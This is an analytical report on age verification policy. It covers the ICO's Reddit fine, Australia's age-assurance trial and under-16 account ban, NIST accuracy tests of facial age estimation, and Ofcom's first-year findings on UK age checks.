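In July 2025 Reddit began asking users to declare their age when opening an account and requiring an identity document or a selfie for access to mature content. The ICO gave Reddit no credit for either measure when it set the fine. According to Reed Smith, the ICO treated changes as neutral if a company made them after the period under investigation or to comply with the Online Safety Act.

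The ICO told Reddit that relying on self-declaration presents risks to children because it is easy to bypass, and said it would keep the platform's practices under review. It fined Reddit for having no robust age check, but the period covered by the fine ended just as Reddit began asking for users' ages at sign-up. The ICO didn't decide whether asking would have been enough to avoid a fine.

It is fairly clear that a site like Reddit cannot rely on self-declaration alone. When announcing the fine, Information Commissioner John Edwards said that self-declaration "is not enough when children may be at risk". On 12 March 2026, the ICO published an open letter telling platforms with a minimum age to move beyond it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the ICO also wrote directly to platforms including Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, asking them to show how their checks met its expectations.

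An international test published the same month supports the ICO's view that these checks are easy to bypass. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network, an informal group of privacy regulators, examined almost 900 websites and apps used by children. Its reviewers could get round the age checks on 72% of them, most often where the service used self-declaration. The figure does not show how many children actually bypass the checks.

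The new question also doesn't cover children who read the forums without an account, because Reddit asks it only when somebody opens one.

### Reddit's objection and the end of its appeal

Reddit said on the day of the announcement that it would appeal, arguing that the ICO's interpretation would require it to collect more private information from users (Figueiredo, 2026, *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m for unlawful processing*).

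This is a serious objection, particularly for a site where people discuss illness, sexuality and debt under invented names. A user who uploads a passport has to trust that nobody will connect it to those posts. The objection is strongest for people who only read, because Reddit would have to check every visitor to find the children among them.

The privacy objection to age checks is weaker for people with accounts, because Reddit was already tracking its users, including on advertisers' websites. It could have used some of that data to look for signs that an account belonged to a child, and asked for stronger evidence of age only in doubtful cases. Using the data for a new purpose carries its own privacy risk, but it wouldn't have required everyone to show a passport. Reddit could also have reduced the risk to children without checking ages by giving all users the Code's protections, though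 that wouldn't have enforced its ban on underage users.

Reddit appealed to the First-tier Tribunal on 1 April 2026, and the tribunal scheduled a hearing for March 2027. On 4 December 2026 the ICO announced that Reddit had withdrawn the appeal and that the fine was final and payable in full, as Wraight (2026) reports in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*. Reddit said it still disagreed with the decision but was putting the matter behind it, according to Smalley (2026) in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*.

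The tribunal will therefore never rule on Reddit's arguments about privacy and proportionality. Another platform could make the same arguments, and the ICO could cite its own decision but no judgment upholding it.

### Is a fine enough to change the incentive?

On 5 February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for much the same failings. Imgur had no age checks, no parental consent and no risk assessment. The ICO had fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 in a case that also concerned under-13s. Reports of how many under-13s TikTok had in the UK range from 1.4 million to 1.75 million. TikTok lost a court challenge in August 2026, according to *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026). It agreed to pay the following month, according to *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (The News International,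 2026).

Reddit's fine works out at about £64 for each under-13 in the ICO's 2024 estimate, while TikTok's was between £7 and £9. The ICO doesn't base its fines on the number of children alone. In Reddit's case it also considered the potential harm, how long the failings lasted and the company's global turnover.

For a company deciding whether to check ages, a better comparison is between the fine and the cost of checking. Reddit's fine comes to roughly 63p for each of its approximately 23 million UK users, so checking every user once would have been cheaper if each check cost less than that. But this ignores the users who would leave rather than be checked, and the chance that the ICO would never act. Spread over the seven years, the fine comes to about £2 million a year. A company could still conclude that waiting was cheaper, even though UK law gives it no protection for not knowing its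 users' ages.

The ICO could have fined Reddit more. According to Wraight, the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Reddit's revenue in 2024 was about $1.3 billion, and 4% of that is $52 million, more than twice what Reddit was fined.

### The European Union and California

In its July 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission went further than the ICO and concluded that self-declaration is not an appropriate method of age assurance because it isn't robust or accurate enough. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Act says that platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. This gives Reddit's privacy argument some support in the EU, although a platform making it would still have to protect minors by other means. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in March 2026 the Commission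 opened an investigation into Snapchat, partly over its reliance on self-declared ages. The investigation doesn't establish a breach, but it shows that the Commission is prepared to treat such reliance as a possible violation.

California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modelled on the British one. It gave businesses nearly the same choice between estimating users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk and giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2023 a federal judge blocked the act before it took effect. She reasoned that estimating ages would probably lead businesses to collect more personal data, an objection close to Reddit's, and that applying children's protections to everyone could restrict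 what adults see. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the block on the act's risk assessments, because they would force companies to give opinions on whether their content might harm children. California therefore probably can't require, in the same form, the assessment that Reddit broke British law by not writing. The appeals court sent most of the other questions back to the judge, who blocked the whole act again in March 2025, and California appealed.

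## Australia's trial of age checks: how the methods work and how accurate they are

The Australian government paid for a trial of alternatives to self-declared age shortly before a new law required social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, ran the trial. It concluded in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), the main volume of its final report, that age assurance "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively".

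The trial covered 48 providers. The team interviewed them, compared their claims about their products with how the products performed, and tested systems in a laboratory. It also ran tests at 11 schools with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants, and used "mystery shoppers", who tried the systems as ordinary users would.

The organisers wanted to know whether each method could work at all. They published no ranking, did not test every vendor in the same way, and left policymakers to decide how many errors are acceptable. Their conclusion therefore means that working systems exist, not that any particular product is accurate enough to enforce a given age limit.

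### Document checks

To prove her age with a driving licence, a 19-year-old photographs the licence and takes a selfie or a short video. The software reads her date of birth, looks for signs of forgery and compares her face with the photo on the licence. Liveness detection checks that a live person, not a picture or a recording, is in front of the camera. The provider then works out her age and sends the service an answer such as "over 18: yes". Of the 24 age verification providers in the trial, 18 sent only a yes or no answer.

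The face match is meant to stop a 12-year-old from using her mother's licence. Some systems use an existing record instead of a document. MyMahi, for example, takes the date of birth from school records, according to a correction in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Part E*, which had wrongly listed MyMahi as inferring age.

The trial ran 11,934 tests of age verification, 9,420 of them in schools. In the mystery shoppers' tests, the best systems wrongly passed 2.95% of people who were too young and wrongly rejected 3.07% of those who were old enough. These errors shouldn't be much more common near the age limit, because a birthdate distinguishes a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old as clearly as it distinguishes people much further apart in age.

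Several providers couldn't check whether a document had been reported lost or stolen. Defences were also still developing against injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera by feeding fake video directly into the software.

Most providers avoided storing identity documents or face data for long. A minority kept full copies for every user without being required to, apparently because they expected regulators, police or coroners to ask for them. A breach at one of those companies could expose the documents of everyone it had checked, most of whom might be adults.

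Document checks exclude people without documents, a problem the trial found was worst in remote communities. They also work poorly for children, who have fewer official records. If the age limit is 18, a provider can reasonably expect many people just above it to have some form of identification, but far fewer will if the limit is 16.

### Face scans

Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. Developers train a model on photos of people whose ages they know. Given a new photo, the model estimates the person's age, such as 17.4 years, or the probability that they are over the age limit. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't compare the face with a stored photo or identify the person.

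Vendors therefore need to keep very little data. Most of the 13 vendors in the trial deleted the image after producing an estimate, and two ran the software on the user's device. Users still have to trust that a company deletes the image when it says it does.

In controlled conditions, the best systems' estimates were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years in either direction (the mean absolute error). The trial reports 27,457 face tests in one place and 28,514 in another, a difference too small to matter much here.

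An average error of 1.5 years is impressive for an estimate made from a photo, but it is large when the person is a teenager. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* reports that the trial described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit. For a limit of 16, the zone runs from 13 or 14 to 18 or 19, which covers most of secondary school.

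In the trial, most systems correctly passed at least 92% of adults when passing required an estimated age of 19 or over. This headline accuracy figure doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds also passed, so it is of little use for judging accuracy in this zone.

Face scans were less accurate in poor light, with a cheap camera, at an unusual angle or when the face was partly covered. Some systems were also less accurate for older adults, people who weren't white, and women near the age limit. Face scans exclude fewer people than document checks, but they are least reliable for people whose age is most in doubt. A service that rejects these people usually asks them for a document next.

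### Inference from records and behaviour

Age inference draws a conclusion about a user's age from a fact other than their birthdate. In the trial's example, a provider finds a name and address on the Australian electoral roll, confirms that they belong to the user, and infers that the user is probably over 18 because voting starts at that age. An email address can also indicate age, since one used for 15 years is unlikely to belong to a 12-year-old.

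Other systems use behaviour, such as the complexity of a user's language, the times of day they are active or the features they choose. The software combines these signals into a result such as "likely over 18".

Six of the nine age inference providers in the trial kept none of the raw data. Social media platforms, by contrast, can run age inference continuously on data they already hold, and the organisers warned that this could turn into profiling.

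Inference can misjudge anyone whose records or behaviour are unusual for their age. An adult who has recently moved to Australia won't be on the electoral roll, and a teacher who spends every evening discussing homework may be mistaken for a pupil. The organisers found a risk of bias where signals varied with culture, language or income. They described several systems as highly accurate, but their list of key statistics on inference includes no error rate, so the trial's evidence is weakest for this method.

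### Asking a parent

Parental consent relies on another method, often a declared birthdate, to identify a user as a child. The provider then identifies an adult, tries to confirm that they are the child's parent or guardian, records their permission, and tells the service that the child may enter. The parent should be able to withdraw permission later.

Confirming that an adult is a child's parent is difficult, because an identity document can show the adult's age but often not whose parent they are. Most systems in the trial were designed for conventional families and didn't routinely allow for more complicated guardianship, so a child in foster care could have trouble getting permission from anyone. Parental consent also creates records about two people instead of one, and providers differed in how long they kept them.

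Parental controls differ slightly because a parent sets them up before the child tries to use anything. A phone with a child's profile can send an app a signal that its user is probably under 13, without revealing who the child is. But the signal is only as accurate as the age the parent entered, and the organisers said that services shouldn't treat it as verified. Parents who once helped their children enter false birthdates on Facebook could also enter a false age when setting up these controls.

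Waterfall techniques start with less intrusive checks and ask for a document only if the result is unclear, so most adults don't have to show one. The people who do are mainly young adults and older teenagers, many of whom have no document to show.

### The American tests of face scans

The best source of more detailed figures on face scans is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests algorithms from any developer who submits one. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about 11 million photos from visa applications, border crossings, immigration offices and arrests. NIST keeps updating the results, and the August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms.

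On immigration-office photos of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 years for the worst. Picture quality also affects accuracy. An algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 3.3 years on those photos and 4.3 years on webcam photos taken at the border.

To measure how many children get through, NIST sets the passing age at 25 and counts how many people under 18 the software estimates to be at least that old. This count is a better guide than the average error.

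| Algorithm | Average error, ages 18–24 (years) | 14-year-olds judged 25 or over | 15-year-olds | 16-year-olds | 17-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Idemia (second version) | 2.6 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Yoti (third version) | 3.3 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Unissey | 4.0 | 4.7% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

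These figures from Hanaoka and colleagues are for immigration-office photos, and the percentages give equal weight to both sexes and six regions of birth. Idemia's algorithm had a larger average error than Regula's but passed fewer 16- and 17-year-olds, because the pass rate depends on how often an algorithm greatly overestimates a young person's age. The weakest algorithm estimated that more than half of 17-year-olds were 25 or over. A law that requires only "facial age estimation" could therefore produce very different results depending on which product a company buys.

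Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed a larger share of girls than boys when the pass mark was set at age 25. Yoti's wrongly passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys.

NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. It doesn't try to read skin tone from the photos, partly because an algorithm may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones or eyebrows. With Regula's algorithm, about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa passed as 25 or over, while none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe did. With the newer of Innovatrics's two algorithms, the figures were 17% and zero. The samples for some groups are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Where the adult tier exposes users to harm, these girls lose protection more often than other children.

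The technology is improving. The lowest average error on NIST's visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongly passing people with the pass mark set at 25, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In August 2025, Dermalog's two earlier algorithms passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds, though this may not be the same measure. Innovatrics also reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

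Children's ages are easier to estimate than adults', probably because children's faces change faster. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds in October 2024 was 1.88 years, close to the difference between a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old.

### What a challenge age does

A challenge age is a threshold set above the legal age. If the legal age is 18 and the challenge age is 21, anyone the software estimates to be 21 or over gets in, and everyone else must prove their age another way. Shops do the same when they ask for identification from any customer who looks under 25.

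The effect is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Assume that the software's errors average zero, so that it overestimates as often as it underestimates, and that they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. That implies a mean absolute error of about 2 years, slightly better than the best result in the table above. The share of people of exact age *a* who pass a mark *T* is then

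1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 2.5),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

About 21% of people who have just turned 16 would pass a threshold of 18, which is two years, or 0.8 standard deviations, above their age. About 2% would pass a threshold of 21, which is two standard deviations above their age.

| Exact age | Pass with a mark of 18 | Pass with a mark of 21 |
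|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21% | 2% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% |
| 19 | 66% | 21% |
| 25 | more than 99% | 95% |

The software wrongly stops 34% of 19-year-olds when the age threshold is 18, and 79% when it is 21. Among 1,000 16-year-olds and 1,000 19-year-olds, the higher threshold keeps out about 190 more children and sends about 440 more adults to another check. Those adults have to show a document or accept the minors' tier.

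In practice, errors may not average out to zero. To see how estimates vary for one person, NIST ran the algorithms it was testing on 1,991 photos of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily for years. The algorithms overestimated his age in nearly every photo, often by about five years. If an algorithm overestimated teenagers' ages by two years on average, half of 16-year-olds would pass a check set at 18, and about 12% would pass one set at 21.

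NIST's measurements show the same trade-off. When the pass mark for Regula's algorithm rose from 22 to 25, the weighted rate of children wrongly passed fell from 2.1% to 0.3%, but the share of adults wrongly stopped rose from 6.9% to 12.6%. The adult rate gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so ages 18 to 24 make up only 13% of it. A modest rate across all adults therefore means that most young adults would fail, because the errors fall almost entirely on them.

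Under the same assumptions, 21% of children who have just turned 14 would pass an age check set at Australia's limit of 16, as would 34% of those who have just turned 15. A challenge age of 19 would stop nearly all of them, but also 79% of 17-year-olds, who are allowed to have accounts and may not have a document to prove their age.

### The dispute over the trial

Critics argued that the trial's upbeat conclusions didn't match its data. The Guardian analysed the results and found that facial age estimation was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The organisers had reported no significant evidence of systematic differences between skin-tone groups.

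The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, reanalysed the data and found that one system classified more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. This is more serious than mistakes about 15-year-olds, since no reasonable margin of error covers a gap of six years. The finding concerns only one system, though, and the best algorithms in NIST's tests make such large mistakes much less often.

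The group also questioned the trial's independence. It put the cost at A$6.5 million and noted that the trial team had appointed the only peer reviewer. The reviewer, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, praised the trial's plan in a statement printed in the organisers' report, writing that the trial "looks set to deliver high quality results". He was judging the design, so his statement doesn't show that the findings are sound. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board in protest. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial* also names him among the critics.

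In their report, the trial's organisers call it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to test whether age estimation can enforce an exact limit. They say a service must either accept a margin of error or set the pass mark above the age limit. A higher pass mark will wrongly stop some people who are old enough, and they will then need another way to prove their age. On bias, the organisers said differences between racial groups stayed within recognised tolerances, but acknowledged that vendors had too few Indigenous faces in their training data.

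They are right about how the method works, as the calculation above shows. But they concede a lot, because the law sets an exact age limit. A platform that enforces it with face scans needs a fallback for everyone near 16, and the trial found that a lack of records makes it harder to check children's exact ages. The finding that there are "no substantial technological limitations" is therefore hard to accept. The defence on bias is also weak, because a difference can be within tolerance on average and still be large for 17-year-old girls, as it is in NIST's results.

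### After the under-16 rule took effect

Australia's rule took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, as eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) explains. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, enforces the rule, and the maximum fine is A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double that maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

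Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had removed more than 310,000 others by the regulator's March update, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

The number of children without an account changed much less. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the share with an account on at least one of the restricted platforms fell from 52.4% just before or around when the rule started to 42.1% in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the later figure comes from a survey of 803 children. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the clearest falls were on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

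Australia has roughly 2 million children of those ages, so a fall of ten percentage points is about 200,000 children. The 4.7 million removed accounts must have included many duplicate or unused accounts, as well as some whose owners opened new ones, so the number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how well age checks work. Children may also be less willing to admit in a survey that they have an account once the rules forbid it, so the true fall could be smaller than the survey found.

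Independent surveys also found that most children were still using the platforms. The research company Pureprofile found that 78% of under-16s were still using them (AdNews, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026), and another study put the figure at 85% (Cornell, *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media*, 2026). Both are close to eSafety's figure of 81.5%, which includes children who use a platform without an account.

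Pureprofile's survey helps explain why so many children kept their accounts. Most of the children (69%) had never had a face scan. Close to half of those who had, or about 15% of all the children surveyed, said they had passed as over 16.

Half is also more than the software's errors would explain on a single try. With the errors assumed earlier, about 16% would pass if equal numbers of children of each age from 10 to 15 took one scan. Platforms may have scanned mostly older children, and some children may have had help from an adult.

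Repeated attempts are another likely reason. Platforms let children retry the same check until they got a result of 16 or over, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant told FBC News that one platform allowed an average of 24 attempts a day before reversing the practice. If each attempt by a 14-year-old had an independent 21% chance of success, about half would get through within three attempts.

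The attempts aren't fully independent, since someone who looks young will look young in every photo. But NIST found that the estimates for Kalina changed by about one to three years from one day's picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. In a test video, talking, smiling, frowning and wearing glasses also affected the estimates. A child with unlimited attempts can keep changing the lighting and their expression until an attempt succeeds. Limiting retries would cost almost nothing and would improve accuracy more than a slightly better algorithm.

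Platforms also prompted children to take an age check even when they had declared before December that they were under 16. The birthdates these children had given were probably true, but a face scan could override them if it wrongly estimated a child's age as 16 or over. Someone who had turned 16 but had entered the wrong date would need a way to correct it, but a document or school record would suit that purpose better than a scan.

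eSafety (2026) said in March 2026 that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on any enforcement action by mid-year. The investigations were continuing at the end of July. The government defended the rule by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that a law can be worthwhile even if many teenagers break it, but a shop that sold alcohol to most teenagers without any age check would not be taking reasonable steps.

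The rule also widened the gap between the share of children who used a platform and the share who had an account, from about 34% of the sample to 39%. Children without their own account may watch videos without logging in or borrow a relative's account, and neither gives them the protections of a teen account. Some children may therefore have lost those protections while still seeing much of the same material.

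*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in the share of children using AI chatbots, so there was little sign that they had moved to chatbots from social media.

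## The first year of mandatory age checks in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, ties age checks to content. Unlike Australia's under-16 rule, it sets no minimum age for holding an account. Under the Act, a 14-year-old may use a platform that carries pornography if the platform keeps the pornography from her.

Companies that publish pornography themselves have had to check every visitor's age since January 2025. In July 2025 new duties began for user-to-user services, where people see what other users post or send. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains that the strictest of these duties applies to "primary priority content", meaning pornography and harmful material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. If children are likely to use a service, it must use highly effective age assurance to prevent them from seeing any of this content that its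 terms don't prohibit.

The Act also lists "priority content", such as bullying, incitement to hatred and dangerous stunts. Services have to protect children from this too, but the Act doesn't require age checks for it. Ofcom's code of practice recommends age checks where a service allows such content and the risk is medium or high. It also recommends them where a service bans harmful content but can't currently remove it. Without that second recommendation, a company could avoid age checks just by banning suicide content in its terms, however much of it stayed on the site.

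Ofcom expects most services without highly effective age checks to count as likely to be used by children, so a company gains nothing by not knowing its users' ages. The same is true under the Children's Code.

### What makes a check "highly effective"

Ofcom's guidance sets four criteria for age-check methods. Technical accuracy is how often a method gets ages right in tests. Robustness is whether it still works in poor light, on a cheap phone or when someone tries to trick it. A reliable method gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and a fair one doesn't make far more mistakes about some groups than others. Companies usually rely on independent tests or certification to show that their methods meet the criteria.

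The guidance names seven methods that can meet them: face scans, photo-ID matching, bank records, credit cards, mobile operators' records, digital identity services and age estimates based on an email address. Using a listed method isn't enough by itself. A company that uses face scans without liveness detection, for example, may let in a child who uses a photo of an adult. A company can also use an unlisted method if it can show that the method works.

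Ofcom says self-declaration is not capable of being highly effective. Platforms may still ask for birthdates, but they can't show a user content that the Act requires them to keep from children just because the user claims to be over 18.

Newer methods are more open to dispute. Ofcom is investigating whether the device-level checks run by Aylo, Pornhub's owner, meet the standard, according to Burt (2026) in *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar*.

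### Sixty-nine million checks

In December 2025 Ofcom used its legal powers to question 32 services (19 pornography, nine social media and four dating). These services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December, up from 3 million in the previous six months. Ofcom warns that the sample isn't representative and says the UK total is probably much higher.

The 69 million are checks, not people, so an adult who proved his age on three pornography sites counts three times. The total excludes age inference because a model may estimate the same user's age repeatedly. Monthly checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because many services saved the result of a user's first check.

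On average, the checks classified 57.8% of the users who completed them as 18 or over, or as above the challenge age. The rest included both children and adults who looked too young for a face scan, and Ofcom can't tell how many of them later passed another check, so the figure doesn't measure how often the checks were wrong. Appeals could provide some information about adults who were wrongly rejected, but only six services gave Ofcom data on appeals they had upheld. Some services only let rejected users retry the same method.

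The price of age checks is a poor reason not to use them. Ofcom's median estimate was about 6p per check, and no service in the sample paid as much as 30p. At 6p, checking Reddit's roughly 23 million UK users once would have cost about £1.4 million, a tenth of its fine. Companies may lose more from visitors who refuse to be checked. Daily visits to roughly 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third after the checks began, although the data exclude some VPN users.

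The checks seem to turn children away from pornography services. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) reports that 8% of the 8- to 14-year-olds in a study that tracked their devices visited a pornography service. Half of those children visited only services with checks, and 65% of the visits lasted less than ten seconds. But 47% of the pornography services that children visited had no checks, so a child who leaves one service within ten seconds may be looking for another without them.

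The dating services had less success, even though all four used face scans and photo-ID matching to keep out under-18s. Most relied on face scans without a challenge age, and two had no liveness detection. In December 2025, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the duties began. The samples were small (193 teenagers in May and 118 in December), and visiting an app doesn't prove that someone got past the check. But visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got past the check.

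The dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% of the users they had checked as under 18. Given the number of teenagers visiting, this figure is probably low more because the services rarely caught children than because few got in. The services have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

### Two designs for social media

Social media services generally allow both adults and children, so they use age checks mainly to decide what each user can see. The nine services in Ofcom's sample did this in two ways.

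Five of the services check a user's age only when the user asks for something reserved for adults. Suppose a 14-year-old has declared an age of 19. She can join and post, but when she tries to open a channel labelled 18+, the service asks for a face scan or another check instead of accepting her declared age.

Few users of these services ever complete a check. One service let some long-standing users skip it by accepting an account created before 2012 as evidence of adulthood. Anyone still under 18 in 2025 would have been about 4 or younger when such an account was opened.

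As on Reddit, this design protects the 14-year-old only from material that somebody has labelled. The checks were also weaker than they could have been, because four of the five services used face scans without a challenge age.

The other four services start with the declared age and then keep re-estimating the user's age by inference. If the model's confidence is low, or the user's behaviour doesn't fit the declared age, the service may ask for a face scan, an identity document or other evidence.

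When the same 14-year-old joins one of these services and claims to be 19, the model has almost no behaviour from which to estimate her age. If the service relies on the birthdate she gave until the model has an estimate, she gets the adult tier in the meantime and may see the content that the minors' tier would have hidden.

The delay matters even if the model eventually identifies every child. If 1,000 such children joined every day and the model took an average of 30 days to identify each one, about 30,000 unidentified children would be on the service at any time.

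Ofcom's position is that a service using inference must protect every user it hasn't determined to be an adult, including those the model hasn't yet classified, "even where users may have self-declared as over 18". The 14-year-old would then start in the minors' tier and stay there unless the model wrongly classified her as an adult. A 40-year-old who joined on the same day would start there too. He could get out sooner by scanning his face, but inference was supposed to make that unnecessary. A company worried about losing new adult users therefore has a reason to trust their self-declared birthdates, which Ofcom's position rules out.

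Companies gave privacy as a reason for both designs. In the first, they ask a small number of people for sensitive evidence, such as a face scan. In the second, they analyse everyone's activity but ask most people for no evidence.

According to Ofcom's summary of the ICO's view, a service may use profiling for age assurance to find under-13s who have got past a robust age gate, if it can show that this is necessary, proportionate and effective. A service that bars under-13s may not use profiling to make up for a weak or missing gate. Reddit, which checked nobody's age at sign-up, therefore couldn't have satisfied the ICO just by searching its tracking data for signs of children.

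### How Ofcom tested the models

Ofcom asked the four services that use inference how many users they were protecting as children. It then used several sources to estimate how many children used each service, and compared the two figures. If a service had many more child users than protected users, it was probably treating some children as adults.

The figures didn't always match, and in some cases the services' numbers were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. It called the differences significant but didn't quantify them or name the services.

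The most important caveat is that Ofcom's estimates include children who use a service without logging in, while the services' figures generally count only accounts. A service could recognise every child with an account and still fall short of Ofcom's estimate. Two of the four services also said they keep harmful content from anyone who isn't logged in, so they may not need to recognise children without accounts.

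But the comparison can also make a model look better than it is, because adults whom the model mistakes for children add to the number of protected users. The table shows this for an imaginary service with 20 million adult users and 1 million child users, 100,000 of whom never log in. It compares a perfect model with one that recognises 70% of the children with accounts and mistakes 1% of the adults for children.

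| | Perfect model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Children protected | 900,000 | 630,000 |
| Adults treated as children | 0 | 200,000 |
| Total the service reports | 900,000 | 830,000 |
| Shortfall against 1 million child users | 10% | 17% |
| Children with accounts whom the model misses | 0% | 30% |

The two models differ by only seven percentage points in the comparison, even though one of them leaves 270,000 children in the adult tier. If that model misclassified a few more adults, its figure would match the perfect model's. A large shortfall is a reason to investigate, but a small one doesn't show that a model works.

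The services' totals also include children who gave their true ages, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the birthdate and the model. Based on Ofcom's user-age survey, a big platform that believed every birthdate would still have protected roughly four-fifths of the children with accounts. A model should be judged by how many of the remaining fifth it finds, and the totals don't show that number.

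A better test would be to check how the model classifies a sample of users whose ages are known from documents. The services are best placed to do this, and Ofcom has told those using inference to switch to a listed method or add one, unless they can produce reliable evidence that their current approach is highly effective. On 15 July 2026, the day it published its findings, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was complying with its duties to protect children from harmful content. It said it had particular concerns about TikTok's approach to age assurance.

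### What children still saw

Ofcom surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the duties began, and again in November and December. In the first survey, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% in the second. Ofcom treats this as little change.

Over the same period, the share of children who said they had seen something inappropriate that made them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. These lower figures depend on how the children felt, whereas for the higher ones Ofcom prompted children with a list of content types based on the Act. The fall is welcome, but it is a poor measure of protection, because material that encourages an eating disorder may not upset a child who is looking for it.

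Children also reported modest changes. In a separate survey of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile, 56% had noticed some change online since July 2025. Only 16% said they were seeing less upsetting or inappropriate material, and 11% had lost access to something they could use before. Parents reported similarly small effects.

*Online Safety*, by the law firm RPC, says Ofcom's findings suggest that the measures won't significantly reduce harm to children online. That is a reasonable worry about the system as a whole, but the survey can't show that the age checks themselves fail.

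Ofcom offers five possible reasons why children's exposure to harmful content hasn't fallen. Age checks may misjudge some children's ages, and other children may get round the checks. Some children may see harmful content before a service applies its protections. Moderation systems may miss the content, and recommendation systems may keep putting it in children's feeds. Moderation and recommendation failures can affect children even when a service has their correct age.

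The survey also covered bullying, hatred and other priority content, for which the Act doesn't require age checks. Even when a service has established that a user is 14, it can fail to remove messages that bully her.

Even very good checks might have had only a small effect on the overall figure, because most children weren't in the adult tier before the checks began. About 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile had at least one adult account in 2024. Suppose the checks moved all of them to the minors' tier, and a quarter of those in this group who had been seeing harmful content stopped seeing it. If the same proportions held for the 11- to 17-year-olds in the survey, recalled exposure would fall from 70% to about 66%. More publicity about online harm, or a temporary rise in harmful content on one popular app, could hide a change of that size.

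Many children also hadn't encountered a strong age check. Among those who recalled being asked to prove their age, the share who had encountered a method Ofcom considers highly effective rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. The other 57% may have only typed in a birthdate, though an inference model could have assessed some of them without their noticing.

A fairer test of the checks would compare children whom a service had moved out of the adult tier with similar children it had missed. Without that comparison, the survey is weak evidence either that the checks work or that they fail. Ofcom concluded that age checks, combined with the services' other safety measures, aren't yet protecting children effectively from harmful content.

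### Checking for 16 instead of 18

Britain's next rule, like Australia's, will restrict accounts. From 26 May 2027, it will bar under-16s from holding them on most social media platforms (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites* (Telecompaper) lists YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Discord and Reddit among the first 11 platforms. All 11 will have to use highly effective age checks.

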